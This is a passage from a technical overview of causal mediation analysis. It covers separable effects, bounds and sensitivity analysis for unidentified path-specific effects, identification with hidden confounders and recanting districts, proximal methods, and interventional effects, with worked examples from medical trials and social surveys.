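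Their example is intensive treatment for high blood pressure, which may harm the kidneys, with death as the competing event. Let A_Y be the part of the treatment that relaxes small arteries in the kidneys, and A_D the part that lowers blood pressure in the rest of the body. Low blood pressure can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, so A_D can injure them without changing survival. This is called partial isolation, because the effect of A_Y is purely direct but A_D also has some direct effect.

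Isolation fails if both components affect common causes of the outcome and the competing event. The separable effects may still be identified if each component affects different common causes. If both affect the same common cause, the original trial is not enough to identify the effects, as would happen if nicotine and the other components both reduced exercise. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) extends the isolation conditions to treatments that continue over time.

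The 2020 article analyses about 2,600 people over 75 from SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure treatment. After 30 months, intensive treatment had raised the risk of kidney injury by about 1 percentage point and lowered the risk of death by about 1 point. The estimated effect of the kidney component was zero, which suggests that removing it would not prevent injuries. But the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 10 points to an increase of 2, which is too wide to show whether it would.

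### What a future trial could test

A trial that randomised A_Y and A_D separately would identify their effects even if every isolation condition failed. It would also test the dismissible component conditions, since researchers could see whether A_D changes the risk of the outcome among survivors. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) makes a similar point about chemotherapy, which it splits into a toxic component and one that kills cancer cells. A hidden common cause can make the conditions fail, but the components' effects are still well defined if the interventions on the components are well defined.

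For DES, part of such a trial is already possible. Castration and some newer drugs stop testosterone production without increasing the risk of heart disease, so they resemble the A_Y component. Giving testosterone together with DES would resemble the A_D component. These treatments are substitutes for the components, not physical parts of DES. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025) notes that researchers may use such substitutes if they assume that the substitutes together have the same effect as the original treatment. To test this assumption, the 2020 article proposes a six-arm trial of the original treatment, its control, and the four combinations of the substitutes.

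Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, doubt that passing these tests would show mediation. Because a trial compares groups, it could show that the other components of cigarettes leave the distribution of blood pressure unchanged even if they raise it in some people and lower it in others. Chen and Lin proved that, with such cancelling effects, the separable indirect effect can differ from zero even when A does not affect anyone's outcome through M. An analyst can rule this out by assuming that each missing arrow means no effect in any individual. The separable effects then equal the natural ones, but the assumption is again untestable, and Chen and Lin consider it stronger than an NPSEM-IE.

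Their objection is serious for researchers who want to know how smoking causes heart attacks. It matters much less to someone deciding whether to permit nicotine-free cigarettes, because the separable effect correctly describes what removing nicotine would do, whatever the mechanism.

Sometimes researchers are mainly interested in the components. The US Food and Drug Administration warned in 2016 that anaesthetics late in pregnancy might harm the child's brain. In records from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, children whose mothers had their appendix or gallbladder removed during pregnancy had a 31% higher risk of a diagnosed behavioural disorder. The anaesthetic or the surgery could be responsible, and no woman in the data had one without the other. Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing an extreme positivity violation*, treat the anaesthetic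 and the surgery as components of one treatment.

Pitts and colleagues start with the components and look for mediators that carry the whole effect of surgery, whereas the usual order is to start with a mediator and look for components. They use recorded complications such as infection, bleeding and premature birth, and assume that the anaesthetic's effect on the brain does not contribute to them. The formula combines the children's diagnosis rates after surgery, at each level of complications, with the complications of women who had no operation. If surgery also harms the child in a way the records miss, such as through inflammation, the estimated effect of the anaesthetic wrongly includes that harm. Pitts and colleagues call their assumptions strong and examine how far violations would change the results. A trial could test the assumptions directly only by giving pregnant women an anaesthetic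 they did not need.

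## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for unidentified effects

When data and assumptions do not determine an effect's exact value, they may still confine it to a range. In the job-search example, the path through confidence and work reduced symptoms by between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points. The ends of this range are called bounds, and the bounds are sharp if the same data and assumptions allow no narrower range. In a sensitivity analysis, a researcher supposes that an assumption fails by various amounts and recalculates the effect each time.

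### How much two potential outcomes overlap

Suppose that 70% of a town's residents own a car and 60% own a bicycle. At least 30% must own both, because the two groups would otherwise add up to more than the whole town, and at most 60% can own both. In general, if two events have probabilities p and q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q).

These are the Fréchet bounds, which require only the separate, or marginal, probability of each event. Experiments provide these probabilities for R(0) and R(1), the values of a recanting witness without and with treatment.

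The two-model counterexample of Avin and colleagues uses abstract variables, which we can again read as a drug (A), pneumonia (R), antibiotics (V) and nausea (Y). The effect along A → R → V → Y is then half the share of patients in whom the drug causes pneumonia, meaning those with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. Each of these two events has probability 1/3, so the share lies between 0 and 1/3 and the effect between 0 and 1/6. The effect equals these endpoints in the two models, and a population that mixes patients from both can have any effect in between, so the bounds are sharp.

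### Assumptions that pick one value

Robins and Richardson give two extra assumptions, either of which would identify the natural direct effect when A affects a confounder L of M and Y. The difficulty is that Y(a, L(a), M(a*, L(a*))) contains both L(a) and L(a*). If these are independent, the average of the nested counterfactual is

Σ_l Σ_l* Σ_m E[Y | a, l, m] P(m | a*, l*) P(l | a) P(l* | a*).

If L(a) is instead a function g of L(a*), so that a person's value under one treatment determines their value under the other, the average is

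Σ_l* Σ_m E[Y | a, g(l*), m] P(m | a*, l*) P(l* | a*).

The same assumptions give different answers in the two-model counterexample. If R(0) and R(1) are independent, the drug causes pneumonia in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of patients, and the effect is 1/18. Gong and Zhu's definition gives the same number because it combines values from two different patients. If R(0) determines R(1), the only function that fits the trial results is a complete reversal, in which the drug prevents pneumonia in everyone who would have had it and causes it in everyone else. Monotonicity, a third common assumption, means here that R(1) is never above R(0), so the drug never causes pneumonia.

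| Assumption | Patients in whom the drug causes pneumonia | Effect along A → R → V → Y |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | none | 0 |
| R(0) and R(1) are independent | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| R(0) determines R(1) | 1/3 | 1/6 |

No experiment on these variables could show which row is right. Robins and Richardson point out that neither of their assumptions restricts the distribution of the recorded variables, and they advise against adopting one just to get an answer. A trial could refute monotonicity by finding that pneumonia is more common with the drug, since the drug would then have to cause it in someone. But the lower rate in this example does not confirm monotonicity, because the complete reversal produces the same rate.

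The choice therefore depends on knowledge of the subject. Independence is hard to defend for pneumonia, because a weak immune system would raise a patient's risk with or without the drug. Monotonicity is often more plausible. If workshops on job-search skills make no one less confident, the effect through confidence and work is a reduction of 0.8 points, the smaller end of its range.

For a continuous L, Robins and Richardson show that rank preservation is enough. Under rank preservation, if one person has a lower L than another without treatment, the same is true with treatment. Someone at the 30th percentile of confidence with the booklet would also be at the 30th percentile with the workshops. A trial gives both distributions of L, so we can find g by matching their percentiles.

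Linear models satisfy this condition. If L = αA + ε_L, the treatment adds the same α to everyone's L, so their order doesn't change. The other equations need not be linear for rank preservation to identify the effect, but their form determines how much the assumption matters. Suppose half of people would score 1 for confidence with the booklet and half would score 3, while with the workshops half would score 2 and half would score 4. Let M equal L, and let Y be L × M. Rank preservation pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so the nested counterfactual averages (2 + 12)/2 = 7. Independence gives 2 × 3 = 6. If Y were L + M, both assumptions would give 5, because the average of a sum does not depend on how the values are paired.

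### Bounds on the natural direct effect

With a single mediator and no such L, the natural direct effect is still unidentified for an analyst who accepts only the single-world model. Robins and Richardson derived sharp bounds for this case when all the variables are binary. We first group people by the mediator value they would have under a*:

P(Y(a, M(a*)) = 1) = Σ_m P(Y(a, m) = 1 and M(a*) = m).

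For each term in the sum, experiments give the probabilities of the two events separately but not their joint probability, so we apply the Fréchet bounds.

In Pearl's training programme, 60% of students would do little homework without the programme, and 40% would pass if they were in it and did little. Between 0% and 40% of all students belong to both groups. Another 40% would do a lot of homework without the programme, and 80% would pass if they were in it and did a lot, so between 20% and 40% belong to both of these groups. Adding the two ranges gives a pass rate between 20% and 80% for the nested counterfactual. Subtracting the 24% who pass without the programme puts the natural direct effect between −4 and 56 percentage points. If we assume cross-world independence, the effect is exactly 32 points.

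These bounds require that homework and passing have no hidden common cause. Arvid Sjölander published bounds in 2009 that drop this requirement and assume only that A is randomised. Sjölander and Waernbaum (2024), in *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding*, restate the lower one as

P(Y(a, M(a*)) = 1) ≥ P(Y = 1, M = m | A = a) − P(M ≠ m | A = a*),

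for whichever m gives the larger value, or zero if both are negative. The first term counts people who have M = m under a and a good outcome. Some of them might have a different M under a*, but no more than the second term allows. At the school, 60% of students in the programme do much homework and pass, and 60% of students would do little without it. These could be the same students, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is 100%. The direct effect could then be anything from −24 to 76 points, which is no narrower than if nobody had run the trial of the programme on the other students.

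Controlled direct effects also have bounds when the mediator is confounded. *Bounds on Direct Effect in the Presence of Confounded Intermediate Variables* gives general formulas for these bounds, which earlier researchers had used software to compute for one dataset at a time.

### A trial of cholestyramine

Sjölander and Waernbaum apply their methods to a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The trial compared 1,888 people on the drug with 1,918 on a placebo. Y is 1 for people without coronary heart disease during follow-up, and M is 1 for people whose cholesterol was below 280 mg/dl at the end.

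| | Had low cholesterol | Free of disease, low cholesterol | Free of disease, high cholesterol | Free of disease, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 60.8% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| Drug | 80.7% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 93.1% |

The total effect is a gain of 1.9 points. The estimated direct part of this gain, which does not depend on whether cholesterol is below the threshold, varies greatly with the assumptions.

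| Assumptions, in addition to random assignment | Natural direct effect (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −55 to 9 |
| No hidden common cause of M and Y | −7 to 9 |
| Monotonicity | 0 to 1.9 |
| No hidden common cause, and cross-world independence | 1.3 |

The value of −55 is possible only in a very strange population. Everyone with high cholesterol on the drug would need to have had low cholesterol without it, and everyone with high cholesterol on the placebo would need to develop heart disease if they took the drug and their cholesterol stayed high.

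Kaufman and colleagues had used this trial as a case where monotonicity is reasonable, because the drug should not raise anyone's cholesterol, and neither the drug nor low cholesterol should cause heart disease. With three binary variables, there are 64 ways a person could respond, and monotonicity leaves 18. It also makes each person's Y(1, M(0)) no worse than their Y(0) and no better than their Y(1), so the direct effect lies between zero and the total effect. This assumption narrows the bounds considerably, but it fails if the drug has a side effect that harms some people's hearts.

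### Sensitivity parameters

Between assuming no hidden confounding and allowing any amount of it, an analyst can suppose a certain amount and see what follows. Kosuke Imai, Luke Keele and Teppei Yamamoto proposed in 2010 to measure it by ρ, the correlation between the noise terms of the mediator and the outcome. Take the linear model

M = αA + ε_M,  Y = βA + γM + ε_Y,

with A randomised. Regress M and Y separately on A, and let s_M and s_Y be the standard deviations of the residuals and r the correlation between them. Then

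γ = (s_Y / s_M) × (r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))).

The data supply everything here except ρ. If α = 1, s_M = s_Y and r = 0.5, the indirect effect αγ is 0.5 when ρ is 0, 0.23 when ρ is 0.3, and zero when ρ is 0.5. In this model the indirect effect is zero whenever ρ equals r. If a single hidden variable produces ρ, then ρ is the product of that variable's correlations with the two noise terms. For ρ to reach 0.5, those correlations would each have to be about 0.71 if they were equal.

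This is simple to report but depends on the linear equations. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026) allows the noise to have any distribution and ρ and γ to differ between treated and untreated people, but keeps the linear outcome equation.

Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele's method from 2016 requires no such equation. Let U stand for all the hidden common causes of M and Y. The analyst chooses two ratios:

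- RR_UY is the most that the probability of the outcome can vary with U, as a ratio, among treated people with the same M.
- RR_AU is the most that any value of U can be more common, as a ratio, among treated people than among untreated people with the same M.

The second ratio can exceed 1 even in a randomised trial, because comparing people with equal M makes A and U dependent. The two ratios combine into a bounding factor,

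BF = RR_AU × RR_UY / (RR_AU + RR_UY − 1).

The true P(Y(a, M(a*)) = 1) is at least the value from the mediation formula divided by BF. If both ratios are 2, for instance, BF is 4/3, so the true probability is at least three quarters of the formula's value.

For cholestyramine, the mediation formula gives 92.6%, which is 1.015 times the 91.2% on placebo. Hidden confounding could account for the whole direct effect if BF reached 1.015, which happens when both ratios are about 1.14. For the indirect effect, with the two groups in RR_AU reversed, ratios of 1.08 are enough. Sjölander and Waernbaum report 1.01 for both effects, which matches the required bounding factors, but their formula for the ratios gives 1.14 and 1.08.

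They call this a tiny amount of confounding, but a ratio of 1.14 is larger than it looks because the outcome is being free of disease. It could mean that 95% of one group and 83% of another stay healthy, so the second group has more than three times the risk of heart disease. If some value of U were twice as common in one arm at the same cholesterol level, a difference between 95% and 92% would be enough. Sampling error, which Sjölander and Waernbaum ignore, also makes the split between direct and indirect effects fragile. A standard 95% interval for the total effect alone runs from about 0.2 to 3.6 points.

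Ding and VanderWeele's bound can also make a result look weaker than it is. In an invented example by Sjölander and Waernbaum, two ratios of 2.13 could explain away a direct effect, according to the bound. But Sjölander's 2009 bound shows that the nested counterfactual is at least 0.59, compared with 0.54 without treatment, so no amount of hidden confounding could reduce the effect to zero. Sjölander and Waernbaum combine both kinds of information into tighter bounds. In a million simulated populations, these were occasionally much narrower but rarely changed whether an analyst could rule out a zero effect.

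### Methods from 2026

Ratios suit binary outcomes better than test scores or blood pressure. For differences in means, *MediPFN* (2026) uses a bound with a similar structure. The error in the natural indirect effect is at most G × D, where G is the largest difference that a binary hidden cause makes to the average outcome, and D is the largest difference in how common that cause is between treated and untreated people with the same mediator value and covariates. In one simulated setting, G is 1.563 and D is 0.213, so the error is at most about 0.33.

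A single pair of numbers cannot describe confounding that is strong at some mediator values and weak at others. In *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, the analyst can supply a whole function to describe it, but such a function is hard to choose. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, look for a compromise. They group people by how likely a given mediator value is for them with and without treatment. Within such a group, they compare the average of Y(1, m) among people who have M = m with its average among everyone in the same arm of the trial. Without hidden confounding the two are equal. Otherwise they differ by at most

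σ√(k(g − 1)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome after accounting for the mediator and the group. The analyst chooses k, the share of the remaining variance that the hidden cause may explain, and g, the largest factor by which having M = m may multiply the frequency of any value of the hidden cause. The bound follows because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variables' standard deviations.

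Ohnishi and Li use an experiment on attitudes to immigration with 265 participants. The treatment combined a negative tone with a focus on Latino immigrants, the mediator was a score for negative feelings, and the outcome was the harm people expected from more immigration, on a scale from 2 to 8. Assuming no hidden confounding, the estimated indirect effect through feelings is 0.59. The average σ is about 1.47, and the error can arise in both arms, so the range reaches zero when 2 × 1.47 × √(k(g − 1)) is 0.59. If k is 0.25, this happens when g is about 1.16. A prior political attitude could easily be 16% more common among people with strong negative feelings and explain a quarter of the remaining differences in expected harm, so the experiment is weak evidence that the framing worked through emotion.

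*Causal sensitivity analyses for indirect and spillover mediation effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) covers trials that randomise groups of people, where one person's mediator may affect another's outcome. It applies its analyses to a trial on managing chronic pain.

Bounds remain useful even when an average path-specific effect is identified. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) examines the share of people harmed through a path, which depends on the joint distribution of two nested potential outcomes. Under cross-world independence, the direct effect of the training programme raises the pass rate from 24% to 56%. By the Fréchet bounds, between 0% and 24% of students could still fail because of the direct effect when they would otherwise have passed.

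Covariates can narrow this range. Suppose half of the students are strong and half are weak. Without the programme, 48% of the strong students and none of the weak ones pass. With only the programme's direct effect, all of the strong students and 12% of the weak ones pass. The overall rates are still 24% and 56%, but the direct effect harms nobody, because every strong student passes with it and no weak student would have passed without it.

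## Identification with hidden confounders, from 2013

Avin and colleagues proved that a path-specific effect can be identified from data if it has no recanting witness and the graph includes every common cause of its variables. Most studies leave out some common causes. For instance, a patient's general health affects both how badly they react to a drug and how long they live, but researchers rarely have a good measure of it. In a 2013 article in *Cognitive Science*, Shpitser worked out which path-specific effects can still be identified in such cases.

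### Two-headed arrows and districts

If a hidden variable influences both L and Y, we can leave it out of the graph and draw a two-headed arrow, L ↔ Y, in its place. If it influences three recorded variables, we draw a two-headed arrow between each pair.

A district is a group of variables connected by two-headed arrows, directly or through other members. If a graph contains L ↔ M and M ↔ Y, then L, M and Y are in the same district, even if L and Y share no hidden cause. A variable with no two-headed arrows is a district of its own.

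Shpitser's example is HIV treatment. A is the drug, either new (a) or older (a*), L is severe side effects, M is whether the patient takes the doses regularly, and Y is survival. Each variable has an arrow to every later one, and general health is a hidden cause of L and Y. Shpitser's graph repeats the treatment, but one round is enough here. Apart from A, the variables form two districts, {L, Y} and {M}.

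Shpitser builds on a general algorithm for identifying the result of an intervention, which Tian, Pearl and Shpitser developed between 2002 and 2006. It has four steps:

1. Remove A from the graph, and keep Y and the variables that still influence it.
2. Sort these variables into districts.
3. For each district, write down the joint distribution its members would have if we set all their parents outside the district.
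4. Calculate each of these factors from the data, multiply them, and sum over every variable except Y.

For the HIV graph, with A randomised, this gives

P(Y(a) = y) = Σ_l Σ_m P(L(a) = l, Y(a, m) = y) P(M(a, l) = m)

= Σ_l Σ_m [P(l | a) P(Y = y | a, l, m)] P(m | a, l).

The product of the two terms in square brackets, P(l | a) and P(Y = y | a, l, m), is the share of patients who would have side effects l and outcome y. The second term alone does not show how many patients would survive if we caused or prevented side effects, because patients with severe side effects tend to be in poorer health anyway.

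The algorithm fails if one of the factors cannot be computed from the observational data. In the job-training example without C, the graph has both A → Y and A ↔ Y. The only factor is P(Y(a) = y) itself, which observational data do not determine.

### The recanting district

For a path-specific effect, we set the value of A separately for each arrow out of A. This works as long as all the arrows from A into the same district carry the same value. A recanting district contains a child of A on a chosen route to Y and a child of A on a blocked route to Y, so its factor would require A to equal both a and a*. A recanting witness is the special case in which both routes begin with the same child.

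In the HIV graph, suppose that patients take the new drug once a day and the older one twice a day. We may want to know how many lives the new drug saves because it is easier to take, apart from any change in side effects. This is the effect along A → M → Y. The arrow to M carries a, and the arrows to L and Y both carry a*, so neither district recants. The probability of survival is

Σ_l Σ_m [P(l | a*) P(Y = 1 | a*, l, m)] P(m | a, l).

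The following figures are invented.

| | No severe side effects | Severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients on the older drug | 60% | 40% |
| Take doses regularly, older drug | 70% | 50% |
| Take doses regularly, new drug | 90% | 60% |
| Survive on the older drug, irregular doses | 60% | 40% |
| Survive on the older drug, regular doses | 90% | 80% |

The effect is 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points. Poor health may explain some of the deaths among patients with side effects, but this does not bias the result, because health and side effects stay as they are with the older drug and only how regularly patients take their medication changes.

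The formula is the same as the one for a graph without hidden causes, but fewer effects have one. The effect along A → Y alone is no longer identified when L and Y have a hidden common cause, because A is set to a for Y and to a* for L. We would need to know how patients who have side effects on the older drug would fare on the new one. The data show only how patients who have side effects on the new drug fare, and their general health may be different. Of the eight edge interventions in this graph, only four give L and Y the same value of A.

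Another hidden cause can make the effect along A → M → Y unidentifiable as well. If personality affects both adherence and the side effects that patients report, then L ↔ M joins all three variables into one district, and only the total effect can be identified.

### A randomised treatment with a confounded mediator

The simplest graph with a recanting district has a randomised treatment, one mediator M, an outcome Y and a hidden common cause of M and Y. The total effect is identified because the trial gives P(Y(a) = y) directly. The natural direct effect is not identified, because it requires Y to respond to a and M to a*, while the hidden common cause (M ↔ Y) puts M and Y in the same district.

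An invented case shows why no experiment on A, M and Y would help. A medicine cures patients only if their diet suits their version of a gene, and nobody recovers without the medicine. There are two diets and two equally common versions of the gene, but nobody records which version a patient has. The medicine also changes patients' appetites, so those who take it choose a diet at random. Untreated patients eat the diet that suits their gene in model one and the other diet in model two.

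In both models, half of treated patients recover and no untreated patients do, so the total effect is 50 points. Without the medicine, half of the patients eat each diet. If researchers assign both the medicine and the diet, half recover on each diet. The models therefore agree on every experiment. But if patients took the medicine and kept the diet they would have eaten without it, all of them would recover in model one and none in model two. The natural direct effect is therefore 100 points in model one and zero in model two. The mediation formula gives 50 points, which is wrong in both.

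Unlike randomising homework in the homework example, randomising diet is not enough to tell two models apart. Recording the gene would be enough, because researchers could then see which diet untreated carriers of each version eat.

### What completeness means

Shpitser proved that the criterion is complete. Whenever there is a recanting district, two models exist with the same graph and the same results in every experiment but different path-specific effects, as in the diet example. Therefore, no formula can identify the effect without assumptions beyond the graph.

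If there is no recanting district, experiments identify the effect, and observational data identify it exactly when they identify the total effect of A on Y. The formula is the one for the total effect, with a replaced by a* in the factors for districts that A reaches by blocked arrows. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* similarly concludes that the general algorithm needs only one extra step to handle path-specific effects.

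Shpitser warns that the identification formulas are not valid without the cross-world independences of an NPSEM-IE. The proof that other effects cannot be identified applies only when nothing is assumed about the equations beyond what the graph shows. Further assumptions, such as linearity, can make more effects identifiable.

In the river blindness example from *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, willingness to accept care is a hidden cause of both M and Y. The graph therefore contains M ↔ Y, and the general algorithm cannot identify even the controlled direct effect of being in the trial. But willingness affects only one of the two variables in each group, so the recorded rates still give the correct effect, a reduction of 5 points with ivermectin and zero without it. A standard graph cannot show that an arrow is active only for some values of A.

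### Combining several experiments

Researchers often have data from only some of the relevant experiments. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an algorithm for identifying nested counterfactuals from any mixture of observational and experimental data. The algorithm first groups people by their value of M(a*), as in the derivation of the mediation formula, to obtain joint probabilities without nesting. It then adds the other relevant variables, splits each probability by district, and checks each factor for conflicting values of the same variable. A factor without conflicts describes a single intervention, so the algorithm looks for a dataset from which to compute it.

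Take exercise (A), cholesterol (M) and heart disease (Y), and suppose that a hidden cause such as diet affects both exercise and cholesterol but influences heart disease only through them. M and Y are in separate districts, and the formula is

P(Y(a, M(a*)) = y) = Σ_m P(Y = y | a, m) P(M(a*) = m).

Observational records are enough to estimate the first factor, but the second requires an experiment because people who exercise little may also eat differently. The experiment only needs to measure cholesterol, so it could be much shorter than a trial that follows people until some develop heart disease.

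Correa and colleagues proved that if their algorithm fails, the graph and the available datasets do not identify the target. The theorem allows variables to have any finite number of values, so a target on which the algorithm fails may still be identifiable if the treatment is known to be binary. For example, suppose enrolment in job training and employment have a hidden common cause. The algorithm then fails to identify how many of the people who enrolled would have found work anyway, but for a binary treatment, the subtraction shown earlier gives this number from trial and observational data.

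### Effects within subgroups

A firm might want to know the direct effect of sex on hiring among applicants of a certain age. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) gives a method for such questions. Pearl's earlier do-calculus has three rules for simplifying expressions that contain do(a). The rules let us drop an irrelevant observation, replace observing a variable with setting it when no confounding remains, and drop an intervention that has no effect. The do-notation cannot express nested counterfactuals, so Malinsky and colleagues restate the rules for potential outcomes.

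They also give each arrow that leaves A its own node, like nicotine and the other components of cigarettes. A path-specific effect then becomes the result of an ordinary intervention on these nodes. They also have a complete algorithm for finding the effect in a subgroup. For as many of the variables that define the subgroup as possible, it replaces observing the variable with setting it. It then identifies the joint distribution of Y and the remaining variables, and divides it by the distribution of the remaining variables alone.

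An effect can be identified for a whole population but not for its subgroups. Suppose doctors choose a treatment A by looking at a blood test C, which does not itself affect M or Y. Diet affects the test and the mediator, a gene affects the test and the outcome, and nobody records either, so C ↔ M and C ↔ Y. For the whole population, Malinsky and colleagues' formula is

P(Y(a, M(a*)) = y) = Σ_m P(Y(a) = y | M(a) = m) P(M(a*) = m),

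where adjusting for C in the usual way gives both distributions on the right. Among people with the same test result, however, diet and the gene are no longer independent, as with the two coin tosses. They therefore confound M and Y within each subgroup. In the graph, adding C to the target joins M and Y into one district, which recants.

### Proxies for a hidden confounder

If a criterion rules out identifying an effect, recording more variables may help, even if the hidden confounder is not among them. Proximal methods use two proxies, recorded variables that reflect a hidden confounder U. One proxy, Q, may influence the treatment but not the outcome. The other, W, may influence the outcome but has no direct link to the treatment.

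An invented example shows how this works for a total effect when U, Q and W each have two values. Among treated people with Q = 1, 60% have W = 1 and 60% recover. Among those with Q = 0, 40% have W = 1 and 50% recover. We look for a function h(W) whose average matches the recovery rate in both groups:

0.4h(0) + 0.6h(1) = 0.6

0.6h(0) + 0.4h(1) = 0.5.

The solution is h(0) = 0.3 and h(1) = 0.8. The two groups differ only in how common each value of U is, so a function that matches in both groups must also match at each value of U, and therefore in the whole population. If 30% of the population have W = 1, treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 45%. This is lower than the rate in either treated group, because U is distributed differently among treated people. Statisticians call h a bridge function.

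Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, extend the idea to the effect along A → M → Y when U affects A, L, M and Y. They need the average of Y(a, L(a), M(a*, L(a))), which they subtract from the average of Y(a). Leaving out recorded covariates, they solve three equations in turn:

E[Y | a, L, M, Q] = E[h₂(W, L, M) | a, L, M, Q]

E[h₂(W, L, M) | a*, L, Q] = E[h₁(W, L) | a*, L, Q]

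E[h₁(W, L) | a, Q] = E[h₀(W) | a, Q].

The second equation averages over the mediator as it behaves under a*, and the third averages over L as it behaves under a. The answer is the average of h₀(W) in the whole population. The derivation assumes that

- U and the recorded covariates account for all confounding, and cross-world independence holds among people with the same values of both,
- Q is related to L, M, Y and W only through A and U,
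- W is related to A, L and M only through U, and
- Q varies enough with U, a condition called completeness (unrelated to the completeness of a criterion). If both are categorical, Q needs at least as many categories as U.

Bai and colleagues derive three other formulas and combine all four into an estimator that works if the models behind any one of them are correct. They tested it on 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 people in each of five scenarios. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 97% of the time, while intervals from a single formula with wrong models sometimes contained it only 6% of the time. All the simulated proxies met the assumptions, so the test does not show how the estimator performs when real proxies violate them.

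They then studied 174,042 US births to Asian mothers, where A is adequate prenatal care, L is smoking during pregnancy, M is preeclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure) and Y is preterm birth. They estimated that adequate prenatal care, acting through preeclampsia but not smoking, reduces the preterm birth rate by 0.06 percentage points (interval 0.03 to 0.07), or six preterm births per 10,000.

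The proxies are much less convincing than this narrow interval suggests. Q, the mother's marital status, must not affect smoking except through prenatal care and U, but a husband might persuade his wife to quit. W, high blood pressure before pregnancy, must not affect preeclampsia or prenatal care, but it is a well-known risk factor for preeclampsia, and doctors usually schedule more prenatal visits for women who have it. Bai and colleagues list income, housing, stress, violence and discrimination among the hidden confounders. Marital status, recorded as married or unmarried, has too few categories to stand for all of these.

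### Proxies for a hidden witness

*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* deals with the case where L itself is unrecorded. Q and W are now proxies for L. Treatment may affect Q but not W. W may affect the outcome but not the mediator, and Q may affect neither. Apart from L's influence, recorded covariates must account for the confounding of the treatment and of the mediator, but L and the outcome may still share a hidden cause.

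To find the effect along A → M → Y, the method first fits a bridge function of W and M to the outcomes of people with A = a*. It then fits a function of W alone to the bridge function's values among people with A = a, which brings in the mediator's response to the treatment. Finally, it averages this second function over the values of W among people with A = a*, because L must keep its reference value.

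A simpler approach is to adjust for the proxies as if they were L. In simulations with 1,000 people, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 21% to 34% of the time, compared with 92% to 93% for the proximal method.

The article applies the method to an American survey that followed people from high school into work. A is whether a student took a college-preparatory course of study rather than a general one, M is test scores, and Y is hourly wages. The hidden witness is self-discipline and similar traits. Q consists of lateness, absence and time spent on homework, and W consists of suspensions, fights and arrests.

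The estimated effect through test scores is a gain of 3.18 dollars an hour (95% interval 1.17 to 5.20) if the other paths are set as in the college-preparatory course, but a loss of 3.47 dollars an hour (0.46 to 6.47) if they are set as in the general course. The article suggests that people with high test scores but little self-discipline may fit poorly into their jobs.

Invalid proxies could also have produced this reversal. The proxies are valid only if homework does not raise test scores directly, which is hard to believe because homework is meant to give students practice. Suspensions must also not lower test scores, although suspended students miss lessons, and the course of study must not affect fights or suspensions, although it changes a student's classmates. These exclusion assumptions cannot be tested directly from the data because each concerns people with the same value of L,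 which was not recorded.

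## Effects defined by random draws of the mediator, from 2014

If the treatment affects a confounder L of M and Y, recording L is not enough to identify the natural effects, because L is a recanting witness. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* notes that research on health inequalities nearly always has to deal with such confounders, because people's social and economic circumstances affect most other causes of health. In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele, Stijn Vansteelandt and James Robins proposed estimating different effects instead of adding assumptions. Their interventional effects are defined by giving each person a mediator value drawn at random from a stated distribution, rather than the value that person would have had under a or a*.

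### Standardising the mediator

An earlier version of the idea appears in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2012), first presented in 2006. Its standardised direct effect compares two treatments while M is drawn from the same distribution under both, so the treatment cannot affect M. The paper likens this to how statisticians compare death rates in two towns, by applying each town's rate at every age to the same age distribution.

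Didelez and colleagues regard the natural direct effect as undefined when A affects L, since it is unclear whether L should respond to a or to a*. The standardised effect avoids this ambiguity because L responds to the actual treatment and only M is drawn. They accept that a few studies can produce a natural effect directly. For example, researchers could send managers men's and women's CVs with every applicant listed as male, which would show the effect of sex through qualifications. Because such designs are rare, Didelez and colleagues consider standardised effects more relevant in practice.

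VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins defined their effects with potential outcomes. Let G(a) be a random draw from the distribution of M(a) among people with the same baseline covariates C. Then

interventional direct effect: E[Y(a, G(a*))] − E[Y(a*, G(a*))]

interventional indirect effect: E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a*))].

The indirect effect keeps A at a, so its natural counterpart is Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect, not Pearl's natural indirect effect. Leaving out C, we can calculate the middle term as follows:

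E[Y(a, G(a*))] = Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | G(a*) = m] P(G(a*) = m)

= Σ_m E[Y(a, m)] P(M(a*) = m)

= Σ_m Σ_l E[Y | a, l, m] P(l | a) P(m | a*).

The second line drops a condition. In the mediation formula this step required cross-world independence, but here it is valid by design because the mediator is drawn at random, without regard to the person's other characteristics. The third line is the ordinary g-formula for setting A and M. It requires that no unmeasured variable confounds A with M or Y, and that L and the covariates account for the confounding of M and Y. The single-world model is therefore enough for identification.

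Two trials could check the result. The first would record how common each value of M is among people assigned a*. The second would assign a to everyone and randomly assign values of M in those proportions.

Robins and Richardson's formula for the nested counterfactual, which applies when L(a) and L(a*) are independent, gives the same number because averaging P(m | a*, l*) over l* gives P(m | a*). The random draw of the mediator creates the independence that they would have had to assume.

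### Why the parts may not add up

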